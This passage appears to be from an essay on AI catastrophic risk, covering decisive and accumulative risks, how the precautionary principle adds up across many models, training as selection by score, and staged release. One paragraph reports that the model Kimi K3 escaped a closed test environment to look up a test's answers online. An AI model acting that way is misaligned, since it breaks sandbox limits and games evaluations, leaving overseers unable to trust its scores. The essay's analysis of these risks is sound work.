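One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or ruling out recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites the speed with which COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Those economies recovered, however. Chin offers the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Automated trading had spread over years before it helped wipe out almost $1 trillion in minutes, but prices rebounded within half an hour. Both examples support the claim that a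 collapse would spread widely, but provide little evidence that it would be permanent.

The two kinds of risk call for different precautions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced systems, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants regulators in many sectors to share information and look for signs that disruptions are combining. She argues that the complexity of these effects, which critics might say makes them too hard to predict, is a reason to monitor them. But she doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, so officials wouldn't yet know when to act.

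The philosopher Vredenburgh uses the same contrast to question whether accidents will give enough warning. Nuclear war is a decisive risk because a few people control the weapons. Financial crises are the model for accumulative risk. For decades banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. A serious AI accident might persuade the public to support a ban, but an accumulative risk may produce no such accident until it is too late. Central banks now test whether banks could survive an imagined shock, and Vredenburgh would like similar methods for AI. A hospital could, for instance, practise working for a day without its AI systems.

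Vredenburgh also shows that the precautionary principle can give opposite answers depending on how many decisions it covers. Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and each new AI model adds a chance of one in 100,000. Each model easily passes on its own, but 500 models together carry a risk of about one in 200, five times the limit. The problem also applies to decisive risks, since each model may be only slightly more capable than the one before.

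The ruin argument is a reason to add up the risk across the whole series of decisions. That answers part of Vredenburgh's objection, but someone still has to decide which decisions belong to the series. The series could include one company's models, every company's models or every new technology, and the total risk of a long enough series would exceed any limit. A fixed yearly risk allowance for all advanced models would be a workable compromise if regulators could estimate each model's risk and governments agreed to share the allowance. Neither condition holds now, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view.

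### Training is neither top-down nor bottom-up

Engineers shape an AI model's behaviour by choosing the data, the tasks and a way of scoring the results, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. A computer then makes a great many small adjustments to the model's weights, each intended to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the adjustments make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Engineers therefore select behaviour by its results, much as plant breeders select plants.

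The process also builds on its own results, which Taleb and colleagues treat as a mark of bottom-up development. For example, Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

But training lacks the local tests in real conditions that bottom-up development also requires. Developers usually test the adjustments by scoring the model on their own computers. They then release all the adjustments together in one finished model, which millions of people may start using within days. AI training therefore resembles plant breeding in how it produces behaviour, but the model's release resembles that of a new engineered crop in how quickly and widely it reaches people.

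Selecting for a score can also miss faults, or even favour them, as breeding for pest resistance did with the Lenape potato. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped from a closed test environment to look up a test's answers online. If looking up answers this way earns the same score as solving the problems, training on that score may make such behaviour more common.

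Rapid adoption and uniform use, two of the features that "top-down" combines, apply to most popular AI models. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if important institutions rely on the same models, they may fail at the same time. A hosted model is easy to correct because one update changes it for everyone, but a bad update can also affect everyone at once.

Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the public then has 100 million conversations on the first day, the fault will appear about a hundred times. If the developer instead releases the model to only 1% of users, the fault will appear about once a day, and a week of careful monitoring might catch it with far less harm.

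Developers can introduce a hosted model gradually in this way, but they can't limit published weights to 1% of users. They can host a model for several months before publishing its weights, though Moonshot waited about twelve days.
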